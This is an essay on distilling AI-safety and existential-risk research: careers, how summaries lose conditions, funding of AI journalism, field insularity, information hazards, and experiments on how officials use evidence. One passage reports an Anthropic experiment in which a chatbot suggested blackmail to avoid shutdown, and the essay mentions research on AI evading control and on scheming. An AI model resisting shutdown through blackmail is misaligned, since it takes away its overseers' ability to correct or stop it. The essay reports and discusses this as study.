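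Hiring made the problem worse. Many organisations advertised mainly within effective altruism because they valued people who shared their mission, and some younger staff had never worked anywhere else. Interviewees talked about being careful not to "use up weirdness points" with outsiders, most of whom wouldn't know the phrase. The interviewer recommended recruiting more widely. A commenter objected that staff from elsewhere might subtly change the message in frustrating ways. The interviewer partly agreed but said it depends on the job. If researchers supply the content, an outsider may be better at noticing jargon, and for policy work, knowing the official's world may matter more than knowing the organisation's. This division of work seems right, provided the researchers also see the final text.

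A smaller group of interviewees strongly believed that the main problem was too little communication of any kind. The interviewer warned that starting the interviews with questions about each organisation's own practices may have led people to talk about quality instead of quantity.

The study covers one period, and more recent evidence comes from individual organisations. Some now spend much more on communication, as MIRI's move into outreach shows. Newer fellowships look for people who already have some of the skills. The *AI Blogging Fellowship* (2025) aimed to recruit 15 people who knew the subject and had opinions about it but did not yet have a blog. They would write three posts in six weeks while keeping their jobs. The FRAME Fellowship instead recruits people who already make videos and other content. According to Manifund, its mentors include Miles and the team behind AI in Context,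 and one participant was raising money from donors to cover the basic costs of attending.

Good writers are still scarce. A staff member at the funding platform Manifund, who gave $10,000 to a writing fellowship at the magazine *Asterisk*, explained that Manifund had struggled to find people who wrote clearly and understood AI safety projects. The staff member also thought that producing writers was at least as important as producing writing, which is close to what Wentworth had asked for in 2022.

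### Why few people make a career of it

Olah and Carter thought aspiring distillers lacked a career path, places to learn and role models. They saw the underlying problem as other people not counting distillation as research. Drossbucket quotes this passage and adds that distillation is a different kind of activity from the research that universities support. Distillers return to the same ideas out of curiosity, and outsiders can find it hard to see what they are working towards, which makes it difficult to write a convincing grant application, let alone a job description.

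People who are good at distilling also tend to leave. A commenter on *Another call for EA distillers* argued that most become researchers, because the skills overlap so much and research brings more status. Wentworth believed that Xu had taken on adjunct work with this in mind, called it a good strategy and expected many others to do the same. The applicant who criticised the practicum described distillation as a "Plan B" if research engineering didn't work out. Even when distillation is praised, the person praised is often a researcher. *Retrospective PIBBSS Fellowship 2024*, for instance, commends Magdalena Wache's strong distillation work as part of a project to formalise a mathematical theory of causality.

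Time spent distilling isn't wasted, since a researcher who has learned to explain things will go on doing so. But Wentworth expected people who specialised in distillation for the long term to get better at it, and few stay long enough. Julian Hazell, who wrote *Another call for EA distillers*, doubted that the best researchers are also the best distillers, because many excellent academics can't simplify their main ideas for a general audience. One LessWrong commenter suggested that many people who want to do alignment research wouldn't be very effective at it and might do more good as distillers. If Olah and Carter are right about how much understanding distillation requires, only some of them would. Presenting distillation as a fallback for weaker researchers is also unlikely to attract people to a job that already lacks prestige.

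Another commenter on Hazell's post noted that distillers can work from anywhere and at any hour, whereas researchers often need to live near a research group. But distillers can't easily get steady pay. Most of the grants described here lasted only months, and several came from the same fund, so a distiller who wanted to stay in the field would have to keep reapplying to very few funders.

### A shared organisation

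Most organisations in effective altruism are too small to employ a distiller, so Hazell proposed in 2022 that an independent person or a new organisation could serve all of them. If a research group produces one paper every two months that deserves a distillation, and each distillation takes two weeks, the work would fill about a quarter of one person's time, so four such groups could share one distiller.

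An organisation with several distillers could give them colleagues, an editor and a more senior job to aim for. It could also afford audience research that a single group can't, and the interview study separately recommended that funders consider an agency to do such research for many organisations. Distillers whose pay doesn't depend on one team would find it easier to point out gaps in that team's argument.

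The drawback of sharing a distiller is that they have to learn a new subject with each client, while an adjunct can keep using what they learn about one team's ideas. If every subject took as long to learn as agent foundations did at Dovetail, the two weeks in the example would be far too short. Sharing therefore suits groups that work on related problems, or papers that a well-read outsider can follow. Each group's researchers would still need to check the drafts.

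One reader suggested a cheaper alternative, a bounty of $10 or $20 for a one- or two-paragraph summary of a paper. Hazell replied that somebody would have to describe each task and judge the results, and that it would be better for one person to become really good at the work. At AISafety.info's rate of pay, $20 pays for less than an hour and a half of writing, hardly enough time to read a difficult paper.

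## What does an organisation give up when it simplifies research?

A summary has to leave out most of a long paper, however much time and funding the distiller has. The cuts make it easier to read and share, but they usually remove some of the conditions under which the finding holds. Organisations also have to decide how widely to share a summary, whose funding to accept and, occasionally, whether to write it at all.

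### How readers understand a short sentence

Scientists often state a result as a generic, a present-tense claim about a whole category without a word like "some" or "most". "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events" is a generic. It is short and easy to remember, but it leaves out which patients took part in the trials and how many benefited.

*Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) tested whether laypeople and scientists understand generics in the same way. The 192 laypeople had at most an undergraduate degree, and the 240 experts had a graduate or professional degree, mostly in psychology or biomedicine. Each participant read 18 one-sentence conclusions from recent journal articles. Six were generics, six were in the past tense, and six contained "might" or "the study suggests". Participants rated on five-point scales how broadly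 each conclusion applied, how credible it was and how likely they were to follow it up.

Psychologists rated the generics about a third of a point less broadly applicable than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers rated them about half a point less. Experts from other fields did not clearly differ from laypeople, and two chatbots gave higher ratings than laypeople. The gap between these two groups of researchers and laypeople is modest, but it weakens the usual safeguard of asking the author to check a summary. A scientist may approve a generic because they read it narrowly, and the public will then apply it to more people than the scientist intended.

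Using the past tense is a partial remedy. On average, participants rated past-tense versions 0.36 points lower than generics for how broadly they applied, and found them very slightly more credible. A distiller can therefore write "reduced" instead of "reduces" without making the summary longer or less convincing. However, psychologists adjusted their ratings more than laypeople did, so the change had the most effect on readers who were already cautious.

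Hedging made the sentences somewhat less credible. The word "might" was probably the main reason, since several participants complained that it conveyed almost nothing. When Peters and colleagues asked how best to report a significant result of medium size, 64% of the human participants chose "this study suggests", and only 6% chose the generic.

A distiller who wants laypeople to know the limits of a finding may have to state them, for example that the trial included only people who had already had a heart attack, though the study did not test this. Such details take up space, and readers who give up halfway through a careful paragraph may miss the finding. So it makes sense to keep only the conditions that would change what readers conclude, like the assumption of constant risk in Thorstad's argument.

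### How "one in six" loses its conditions

Numbers are even easier to repeat without their conditions. *The Precipice* puts the chance of any existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, and that estimate comes with at least four conditions. It is Toby Ord's own best guess, reached by judgment after reviewing the evidence. It is approximate, and Ord warns that each of the separate estimates behind it could easily be three times too high or too low. It includes catastrophes that leave survivors. And it allows for people responding to the dangers, so it isn't a forecast of what will happen if nobody acts.

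The wordings in the table are invented, but each differs only slightly from the one before.

| Wording | Conditions lost |
|---|---|
| Ord's best guess is a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe in the next 100 years | The margin of error, and the allowance for people's response |
| An Oxford philosopher has put the risk of human extinction this century at one in six | Also that the figure is a guess, and that it includes catastrophes with survivors |
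| Humanity has a one-in-six chance of dying out this century | Also whose figure it is |

The last version sounds like a measurement and omits how much of the total comes from one source. Ord puts the risk from AI alone at one in ten, so a reader who considers that danger negligible should roughly halve the total. Someone who has only the total can't make that correction, and may not know that other methods give very different estimates, such as the one in 1,000 that a reviewer of the book suggested.

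Ord had good reason to publish numbers, because people understand phrases like "a small but real chance" in very different ways. A number lets readers disagree precisely. Adding "by Ord's own rough guess" keeps this advantage and restores two of the missing conditions, that the estimate is Ord's own and that it is rough.

### Reaching more people or being better understood

The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the effective altruism community, argued for caution in an essay on what it called the fidelity model of spreading ideas. The model compares methods by how many related ideas they can cover, how much nuance they allow, whether people encounter the message in a setting where they might reconsider their views, and whether the speaker can adjust in response to the audience. A weekend conference does well on all four criteria, while a television advertisement does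 badly. The Centre therefore favoured slower methods, even though they reach fewer people.

The underlying concern is that people who half understand an idea will pass on the part they remember, making the idea harder to explain correctly later. Effective altruists had seen this happen with "earning to give", the advice that some people can do the most good by taking a well-paid job and donating much of their income. Many outsiders came to think this was the movement's main recommendation.

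The reply is that too little communication is the bigger mistake. This argument came up in the 31 interviews with existential-risk organisations, where some people also said that colleagues distrusted planned communication because they thought it conflicted with seeking the truth. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) describes organisations that agree. Jeffrey Ladish, who founded the AI research nonprofit Palisade Research, decided there was now plenty of research on how AI can evade human control and too few people to explain it. ControlAI, a British campaign group, had just over 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, while one video it paid another creator to make had 1.6 million.

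The disagreement depends mainly on how much harm a misunderstanding does. Suppose, for illustration, that a workshop reaches 100 people and 80 of them understand the idea, while a video reaches 1.6 million and only a fifth do. The video leaves 320,000 people with the right idea and 1.28 million with a wrong one. If each misunderstanding does a quarter as much harm as each correct understanding does good, the video's harm cancels its good, and the workshop is better. If a misunderstanding does a tenth as much harm, the video is far better. Nobody in this debate has measured that ratio, which probably differs between subjects. A misunderstanding does little damage if it leaves a viewer vaguely supporting more safety testing, but it does more if it leads an official to write a bad rule.

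Seeking a larger audience can also change the explanation itself. At the creators' event that the Inquirer covered, Drew Spartz, who makes YouTube videos about AI risk, described his video on an experiment by the AI company Anthropic. In the experiment, a chatbot suggested that it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped at first. Spartz then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in Anthropic's paper, and the video got 10 million views.

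The same experiment appears in *The AI Doc*, a documentary released in 2026. When the director asks whether anyone taught the model to do that, Ladish answers that it learned to on its own. In *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (2026), Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, calls this misleading. She says that Anthropic's researchers put strong pressure on the model and went through hundreds of prompts before they got the result. Ladish's answer could be literally true, since a model can do something in a contrived situation without being trained to. But viewers who don't know about the prompts will think the behaviour arises much more readily than the experiment showed. An experiment designed to provoke blackmail can show that a model is capable of it, but not how often it would happen in ordinary use.

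The fidelity model is most persuasive for a new idea, because whoever explains it first strongly influences how people talk about it. It is less persuasive once the idea already appears in films and parliamentary debates, because people will form opinions about it even if an organisation stays silent and leaves others to explain it.

### When explaining looks like campaigning

Tani reported in October for the news site Semafor that the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit close to the AI safety movement, would spend $10 million on coverage of AI by the end of 2027 (*AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, 2026). Tarbell already paid for reporters to work in newsrooms such as Bloomberg, *Time* and NBC News. Its earlier grants for reporting were much smaller, totalling about $400,000 over four years (Abu-Fadel, *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end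 of 2027*, 2026).

The first $480,000 went to *Machine Gods*, a video show by two technology journalists in partnership with the American broadcaster NPR. NPR's own "Power and Influence" team received $250,000. Roush (2026), in *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*, lists "foundational explainers" among the programme's priorities, along with investigations of AI companies and their lobbying. Supporters might see the explainers as a public service, but critics can point out that the same fund pays for reporting that may damage the companies its donors worry about.

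Manifund's page *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists about $26 million in grants to Tarbell since 2022. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave 89% of that. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns about risks from AI, gave smaller amounts.

In 2025, NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. According to *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025), OpenAI complained privately that the reporter was a Tarbell fellow and that the Future of Life Institute, one of the groups in the story, helped to fund Tarbell with a grant. OpenAI did not dispute the accuracy of the reporting in its complaint. NBC quietly added a disclosure to the article.

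Other critics argue that the money influences coverage as a whole. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reviewed articles by Tarbell's 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among the most common subjects. Weiss-Blatt had made a broader charge earlier in Techdirt's *2023*, which describes a "well-oiled 'x-risk' machine" that effective altruist organisations had funded with half a billion dollars. That piece long predates the $10 million programme, but its argument also applies there. If the same donors pay for the research, the policy groups and the explainers, the public may mistake one network's opinion for a consensus.

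The evidence for an effect on coverage is weak. The Washington Examiner didn't compare the fellows with other reporters on the same beat, who may have written about much the same things. It also counted articles on deepfakes, bias and energy use as examples of the donors' concerns, which is hard to reconcile with Weiss-Blatt's complaint that the half a billion dollars did not go to nearer-term problems such as disinformation and fairness.

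Tarbell and its donors reply that they have no control over what reporters write. Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, told Semafor that one firewall separates donors from Tarbell's work and another separates Tarbell from the newsrooms. Tarbell also names anyone who gives more than $10,000. Coefficient Giving's communications director said it had no involvement in coverage decisions and described its belief that AI could bring great benefits but also unprecedented risks as "a common-sense view". Tani reported that some of the fellows' scoops were positive about AI and others were critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI, but he still advised editors to think twice before accepting reporters whose pay comes from a group with a point of view.

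Firewalls are a good answer to the charge that donors dictate articles, but a fund that decides which subjects get reporters still affects what the public hears about, even if every reporter is independent. Other sources of funding have similar problems. *The case for journalism on AI*, by a member of Tarbell's staff, argues that revenue from clicks discourages in-depth reporting, and cites a colleague's estimate that only about 20 journalists worldwide covered AI full-time. Companies also fund journalism. *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI* (Tofel, 2026) reports that OpenAI has given American newsrooms $25 million in cash, some of it through intermediaries. Richard Tofel, who used to run the business side of the investigative newsroom ProPublica, has long resisted vetting donors for their politics. He thinks a newsroom with a list of banned donors invites doubts about whether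 it can cover them fairly, and seems to endorse everyone not on the list.

The line between explaining and persuading is even less clear for independent creators. The Future of Life Institute says it may fund projects such as a newsletter that explains new AI safety papers, which would be distillation in the ordinary sense, and it requires creators to disclose its support. The FRAME Fellowship required its video makers to devote 60% of their output for eight weeks to AI's effects on society. This requirement set the subject but not the conclusion, and sponsored creators don't always agree with their sponsors. Hank Green, whose science channel carried a video sponsored by ControlAI, told the Inquirer that he leans towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone.

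Some experts avoid warning the public because they fear for their reputation. In *Crying Wolf* (2024), the psychologist Lucius Caviola and colleagues reported ten studies with more than 5,000 participants, including AI researchers and local policymakers. People were reluctant to warn about unlikely but very large risks because they expected to be blamed if nothing happened, both for being alarmist and for wasting public money. They were more reluctant when they would be the only person giving the warning or when the risk was speculative.

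Extinction risks are usually speculative, so the public may hear fewer warnings than experts privately think are justified. A distiller can make it easier for researchers to speak by reporting what several of them believe, so that none of them has to give the warning alone. But a distiller who drops the probability from a warning exposes its author to more blame later, because "disaster is coming" is wrong if the disaster doesn't happen, while "there is a 5% chance of disaster" is still a reasonable statement.

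### Learning from the same summaries

Shared summaries can give a field common terms. Many interviewees in the communication study wanted this because neighbouring technical fields used such different vocabulary that they struggled to work together. But people who learn from the same few summaries may pick up the same mistakes.

Suppose a paper contains a subtle flaw that any given researcher has an 80% chance of missing. If 20 people study it independently, the chance that all of them miss the flaw is only about 1%. If one person reads the paper and the other 19 rely on that person's summary, the chance is 80%. The summary does much less harm if few of them would have read the paper anyway. With only two readers, the chance that both miss the flaw is 64%. A summary therefore weakens independent checking most when it replaces reading by people who could have found the error.

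AI safety may be especially exposed to this. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field that has built its own training programmes, funders and places to publish, largely outside universities. Many of its researchers live and work close together in London or the San Francisco Bay Area. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, blames Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers for what he considers a misguided enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a neural network. Academic researchers complain that newcomers to the subject don't engage with the existing literature and so "reinvent" its methods.

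One group of critics compares research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with studies of ape language from 50 years ago. They worry that a small, close-knit group of researchers who already expect AI to be dangerous will read too much into odd behaviour. Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder and also one of the field's main funders.

People in the field have reasons for working this way. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Apollo Research, points out that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, compared with three years elsewhere. Alex Altair, who leads Dovetail, finds it much easier to assess applicants he already knows. Forums such as LessWrong also give authors detailed comments within days, which few journals can do. But speed and familiarity don't help if everyone who comments has learned the subject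 from the same material.

*Democratising Risk* (2021), by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, makes a similar criticism of existential-risk research in general. They argue that much of the field relies on a "techno-utopian approach", which combines strong longtermism with a particular view of moral value and the hope that technology will transform humanity. These commitments affect what the field counts as a catastrophe, though few people share all of them. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to separate the study of how humanity might die out from the ethical question of how bad that would be, and to include a wider range of people in both. They also reported that some colleagues had urged them not to publish, partly for fear of losing funding.

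A newcomer who learns to define "existential risk" in terms of lost potential also picks up the assumption that unrealised potential matters most. Someone who cares mainly about the people a disaster would kill might count different disasters as existential. A summary can use the standard term and say in a sentence that it depends on a moral view. Organisations can also ask someone outside the community to check a draft for assumptions as well as jargon, and include a serious critic on a course's reading list.

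A few shared summaries are still better than none, because without them many newcomers would be confused and some would give up. The danger is greatest when readers stop at the summary, or when one funder pays for most of the summaries and most of the people who might correct them.

### Research that distillers should leave alone

Some true findings are dangerous to explain well. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information may cause harm or help someone to cause it. He distinguished the hazards of specific data, such as a weapon design, from the hazards of a general idea that someone else could develop. Even drawing attention to public information can be hazardous, because a person looking for a way to do harm may not know which of thousands of papers matters.

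Distillers pick out what matters in a paper and explain it, which can make hazardous research easier to misuse. A difficult paper provides some protection because few people can follow it. A clear account that fills in the missing steps and collects related results in one place can be more dangerous than the original, even if it contains no new facts. Prior publication is therefore a poor reason to summarise something hazardous.

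A single writer who misjudges the risk can also publish a harmful summary that everyone else chose not to write. Suppose ten writers independently consider summarising a paper that would be harmful to explain, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it safe. The chance that at least one publishes is about 40%. Bostrom and two colleagues called the general problem the unilateralist's curse, and one of their remedies is for the people involved to decide together. A distiller who finds that others have avoided a subject should ask why before writing about it.

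Secrecy has drawbacks too, because defenders need to understand threats and researchers can't correct work they never see. In 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new research private by default, partly to avoid helping anyone build dangerous AI sooner. Whether or not this policy slowed dangerous AI, it left outsiders unable to check most of a research programme that MIRI later judged largely unsuccessful.

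Organisations may also withhold findings for less admirable reasons. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer about an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who reviewed papers before publication. Most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look. Another former researcher said that claims about AI's benefits had to meet a much lower standard than claims about its harms. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is holding something back for safety or to protect its image.

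Distillers can often avoid the choice, because an official deciding whether to regulate a kind of research rarely needs to know how to do it. A policy brief can explain how likely an accident is, how much harm it could do and which safeguards work, without describing the method. Textbook biology and most work on ethics, forecasting and institutions pose little risk of this kind. When a paper contains something that could help an attacker, the distiller should ask a specialist in that field before drafting, since someone who doesn't know the subject well may not recognise which detail is dangerous.

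## Do summaries change what people understand and decide, and at what cost?

The best experiments on how officials use research are about tax letters, school meals and child nutrition rather than human extinction. Economists and development researchers ran them to learn how evaluations of public programmes affect the people who might act on them. They are relevant to distillation because, in each one, people who make or influence public decisions received findings in a short, plain form.

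### Do officials notice how much good a programme does?

If an official reads that one programme does ten times as much good as another, they should be willing to spend a lot more on it, other things being equal. *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact* (Toma and Bell, 2022) tested whether US officials would spend more on programmes with greater impact. According to the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*, 192 federal employees from 22 agencies took part in 2021.

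Each official read about six hypothetical programmes. Toma and Bell randomly varied how many people a programme reached, how long its effects lasted, and whether it improved something people ultimately care about or only an intermediate step. The official then gave the most they would support spending on it from their department's budget. Toma and Bell combined the three features into one measure of impact and calculated an elasticity, the percentage by which valuations rise when impact rises by 1%. Valuing programmes in proportion to their impact would give an elasticity of 1. The officials' elasticity was 0.33, so they would pay only about twice as much for ten times the impact.

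Two simple aids helped. An "impact calculator" converted a programme's total cost into a yearly cost per person affected. The other aid showed two similar programmes on the same screen instead of one at a time. Toma and Bell repeated the experiment with 500 members of the American public, and the World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?* reports each aid's separate effect on that group. In the table, the figure in brackets is how much more people would pay for ten times the impact, calculated from the elasticity.

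| | Officials | Public |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 0.33 (2.1 times) | 0.21 (1.6 times) |
| Impact calculator | 0.53 (3.4 times) | 0.38 (2.4 times) |
| Two programmes side by side | 0.59 (3.9 times) | 0.46 (2.9 times) |

The calculator is the more interesting aid for a distiller because it adds no information. The officials already had the numbers they needed, but their answers still changed when someone did the division for them.

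Toma and Bell explain this with a simple model. Suppose the evidence puts a programme's impact at *m*, and an official would have guessed *p* before reading it. An official who finds the evidence hard to interpret behaves as if the impact were λ*m* + (1 − λ)*p*, where λ runs from 0 (ignoring the evidence) to 1 (using it fully). If impact has a weight of *w* in the decision, and other considerations such as political appeal make up the rest, the official's sensitivity to the evidence is λ*w*. A low elasticity could therefore mean that officials care little about impact or that they find it hard to judge. A calculator shouldn't change what they care about, so its effect suggests that the elasticity is low at least partly because impact is hard to judge. Officials who felt less certain of their answers also responded less to impact, and both aids made them feel more certain.

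The officials were not spending real money. An elasticity of 1 is also a benchmark rather than the right answer, because an official may reasonably see some value in launching a programme at all, whatever its size. Even so, this is probably the most relevant of the experiments for longtermist research, where the numbers are much further from everyday experience. Nobody has tested whether an elasticity of 0.33 holds over such a range, but if it did, an official would value a programme with a million times the impact only about 95 times as much. Some people in the field have taken an interest in the problem. Toma was affiliated with the Global Priorities Institute, and the Centre for Effective Altruism helped fund the work.

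### How officials revise their beliefs

In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) studied what people do with a new result after reading it. They recruited 400 people, mostly at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, and the rest were split roughly equally between researchers and policy practitioners, such as aid agency staff.

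Participants first estimated how much a hypothetical programme, such as cash payments to families, would raise school enrolment. They spread probability over a range of possible effects, which let Vivalt and Coville measure each participant's confidence as well as their best guess. Participants then saw results from two further studies. Vivalt and Coville randomised whether the surprising result was better or worse than participants had expected, and whether it came with a narrow confidence interval, a wide one or none. (A confidence interval is the range of effects compatible with the data, so a narrow one indicates a precise result.) Participants then gave their beliefs again.

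Vivalt and Coville compared participants' responses with Bayesian updating, the rule in probability theory for combining earlier beliefs with new evidence. Participants departed from it by giving more weight to good news than to bad and by paying too little attention to how precise a result was. In a simulation, a typical participant who read six new studies would end up expecting a gain of 4.5 percentage points in enrolment, when the Bayesian answer was 4.1. They would be 95% sure that the true effect lay within a range 2.2 points wide, when the Bayesian range was 3.2 points wide. The participant would be about 9% too optimistic, but the excess confidence is the larger error.

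The simulation makes these results look firmer than they are. The preference for good news was clear in most versions of the analysis, but not when Vivalt and Coville kept only the answers that fell between a participant's earlier belief and the new result. The evidence on precision was noisier. In another part of the experiment, 308 participants divided real money between cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing that the researchers would carry out one person's choice. Those who saw wide confidence intervals gave 8.4 percentage points less to cash transfers and 5.7 points more to further research, so people evidently do notice uncertainty, at least when they are allocating real money.

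Vivalt and Coville found that policymakers began with higher expectations than researchers and were more certain of them, although they knew less about the programmes. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how they handled new evidence. An organisation therefore can't assume that researchers who write or check its summaries will be free of the errors the organisation is trying to prevent in readers.

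Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, ran a similar experiment with 764 Brazilian municipal officials, most of them mayors, and got a partly different result. The officials guessed how much an early childhood programme would raise test scores in their own municipality. To learn what a real study had found, they could then give up some of their tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States, and on average they gave up tickets worth about $36. After seeing the result, they moved their guesses roughly a third of the way towards it, though about a quarter of them didn't change their guesses at all. Good news had no more influence on them than bad news.

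Both teams did find that people give too little weight to precision. Hjort and colleagues used a study from Colombia that had about 11 times as many participants as another from Jamaica. Under some simplifying assumptions, officials should have given the Colombian study about 11 times as much weight relative to their earlier beliefs, but they gave it 1.8 times as much. Distillers therefore have more reason to worry about readers treating a small study like a large one than about readers hearing only the good news.

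Presentation can help with this. Vivalt and Coville found that people responded more to precision when they saw the number of participants instead of the equivalent confidence interval. A distiller can easily write "in a trial of 40 people", but only when the evidence comes from a sample. Toby Ord's one-in-six estimate of existential risk has no sample size, so a distiller has to express its uncertainty in words or as a range.

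### Mayors who sent the letters

Changing a decision is a bigger effect than changing a belief. In late 2016, newly elected and re-elected Brazilian mayors attended a convention in the capital. Hjort and colleagues sampled 1,818 of them and randomly chose 881 to invite to a 45-minute session on tax reminder letters. An experienced local presenter explained what an impact evaluation is, gave the results of earlier trials, listed the wording that had worked and showed a sample letter. The presenter used no regression tables. After questions, the mayors received a printed policy brief with the same content.

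About 38% of the invited mayors came. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers telephoned the municipalities to ask whether they sent such reminders, without knowing which mayors had been invited. In the comparison group, 31.7% did. Attending the session raised the probability by 10.3 percentage points. The standard error was 5.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to about 20 points. The average gain across everyone invited, including the majority who stayed away, was only about 4 points.

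Even 4 points is a good result for 45 minutes and a leaflet. Mayors who had attended, and the tax officials who worked for them, also had more accurate beliefs about the letters than their counterparts elsewhere, so the information reached the mayors' staff and lasted for more than a year.

It is less clear which part of the session caused the effect. Hjort and colleagues didn't test a version that recommended the letters without evidence, and they acknowledge that this might have worked as well. Some mayors may only have needed to learn that such letters existed, although a third of the comparison group was already using them. It is also impossible to separate the effect of the printed brief from that of the talk. One small clue is that the researchers later emailed a link to the brief to invited mayors who had missed the session, and few of them opened it.

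### A trial of a policy brief on its own

Beynon, Chapoy and colleagues had already tested a brief without a presenter in *What Difference does a Policy Brief Make?* (2012). Their brief was a five-page summary of an inconclusive review of whether farming programmes improve children's nutrition. The programmes increased production and consumption of the foods they promoted, but the reviewers found no evidence of an effect on children's nutritional status, and the studies were few and often weak.

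The 807 participants, most of whom worked for aid organisations, governments or universities, were randomly assigned to four groups. One group received the brief alone. Another received the brief with an opinion piece by Lawrence Haddad, a well-known nutrition expert, and a third received the same brief and opinion piece without Haddad's name. The last group received a brief on an unrelated subject. All participants rated the strength of the evidence for several programmes before and after reading.

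The brief made people more likely to have an opinion on the strength of the evidence. Depending on the programme, the share who had one rose by 11 to 27 percentage points more than in the group with the unrelated brief. But average ratings did not change significantly when Beynon and colleagues combined the three versions. Separating readers by their earlier opinions shows why. For biofortification (breeding crops to contain more nutrients), people who already had an opinion lowered their rating from 2.7 to 2.4 on a four-point scale, while people who formed their first opinion between the two surveys gave it 1.9. Beynon and colleagues thought the review justified a rating of 1, so by that standard even the second group rated the evidence too highly.

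*What is the impact of a policy brief?* (Masset, Gaarder and colleagues, 2013), the journal version of the study, concluded that the brief helped some readers to form an opinion but found no evidence that it changed existing ones. That may be slightly too strong, because ratings of the evidence for biofortification fell by 0.4 to 0.7 points when the researchers looked at each version of the brief separately. The three versions had much the same effect on beliefs, but their readers reported different actions afterwards. An opinion piece may therefore matter more for action than for understanding, though nobody checked whether readers had done what they reported.

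The trial's main weakness is who took part. The World Bank's *Do policy briefs change beliefs* points out that the researchers emailed 75,000 people and only about 1% joined. Half of those had dropped out by the first follow-up survey, and after three months only 233 remained, too few to show whether any change lasted. Those who stayed were probably unusually interested in the subject. Ordinary officials might have weaker opinions and be easier to influence, or they might not read the brief at all.

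People who work with policy briefs also disagree about their value. Beynon and colleagues cite one survey in which 79% of respondents thought briefs were valuable, though some of its questions were leading. In another survey, covering Africa, Latin America and Asia, respondents rated briefs among the least useful sources of information, behind databases, full reports, events and advice from individual experts.

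### How far this applies to existential risk

All four groups of researchers studied ordinary public programmes, and their results differ in how well they carry over to extinction risk. Hjort and colleagues deliberately chose a policy that was cheap, effective and within a mayor's power. An official who reads about extinction risk is seldom in that position. No trial can measure whether a treaty on advanced AI prevented a catastrophe, the official may need the agreement of other countries, and the benefit may never be visible. The results from the tax letters therefore do not justify expecting a 10-point increase in the adoption of policies on extinction risk.

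The finding that people without an opinion are the easiest to inform probably carries over better. Many officials have strong views on taxes or farming but have never thought about, say, how to compare a small chance of extinction with a certain benefit today. A summary might influence them more than the nutrition brief influenced aid workers. A mistake in the summary might also influence them more, and Beynon and colleagues' results suggest that a later correction would have less effect than the first version.

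None of these experiments compared a short summary that keeps its conditions with one that drops them, but the method used in *What policymakers want* (2026) could do so. US local government employees compare pairs of programme descriptions and say which programme, if any, they would recommend for testing or adoption. Details vary at random, such as the cost, the number of participants, and whether the evidence comes from a focus group or a randomised trial. Because each detail varies separately, the researchers can estimate how much it affects the recommendation. They could include or omit a condition like "if the risk falls in later centuries" in the same way.

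### Words, numbers and changed minds

Experts' incentives can affect how they present findings. In one experiment in *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* (2025), by the economists Michael Thaler, Mattie Toma and Victor Yaneng Wang, academic researchers told government policymakers about the size of effects in published papers. Researchers with an incentive to persuade were more likely than those with an incentive to be accurate to use words instead of numbers, and they slanted their words more than their numbers.

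This gives readers reason to be suspicious when a summary calls a risk "substantial" but the paper gives a figure. It also complicates the advice one might draw from Peters and colleagues' study of generics, which found that small changes in wording affect how broadly people apply a claim. An organisation trying to be fair can choose its words carefully, but a figure is easier for others to check.

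The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to inform the public about existential risk, mainly through newspapers and magazines, surveyed people before and after they saw an article or video about AI. In the discussion under *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, the Observatory's founder reported that an average of 22% changed their minds about whether AI is an existential risk, and that the change persisted.

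That effect is large compared with any in the experiments on officials, but some of the difference may come from how it was measured. People who have just read an article about AI and extinction can easily guess which answer the researchers are interested in. The question also has a yes-or-no answer, so a small shift in belief can change someone's answer. More importantly, the survey measures agreement, so it counts a reader who accepts the conclusion for a bad reason as a success but not one who understands the argument and rejects it. This may suit an organisation that wants to raise awareness, but a distiller would need to ask people to explain what they had read.

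### The price of a minute's attention

Most organisations that explain research publish how many people they reached, and a few publish what it cost. Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen tried to put the two together in 2025. Their model was GiveWell, a charity evaluator that publishes its calculations so that donors can change the assumptions. They began with YouTube channels about AI safety because viewing figures are easy to get, and proposed this formula:

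quality-adjusted viewer minutes = views × length × share watched × *Qa* × *Qf* × *Qm*

The first three terms give the time people actually spent watching. When a creator didn't supply data, Abramovitch assumed that viewers watched 33% of each video. The other three terms are judgments:

- *Qa* is the importance of the audience. A person picked at random from the whole world scores 1, and most audiences should score between 1 and 10.
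- *Qf* is fidelity, which here means how well a video conveys its message and how important that message is. The average video by Rob Miles scores 1. If someone would exchange two minutes of another video for one minute of Miles, the other video scores 0.5.
- *Qm* is how far the message matches what the person doing the calculation wants to say, from −1 for the opposite to 1 for an exact match.

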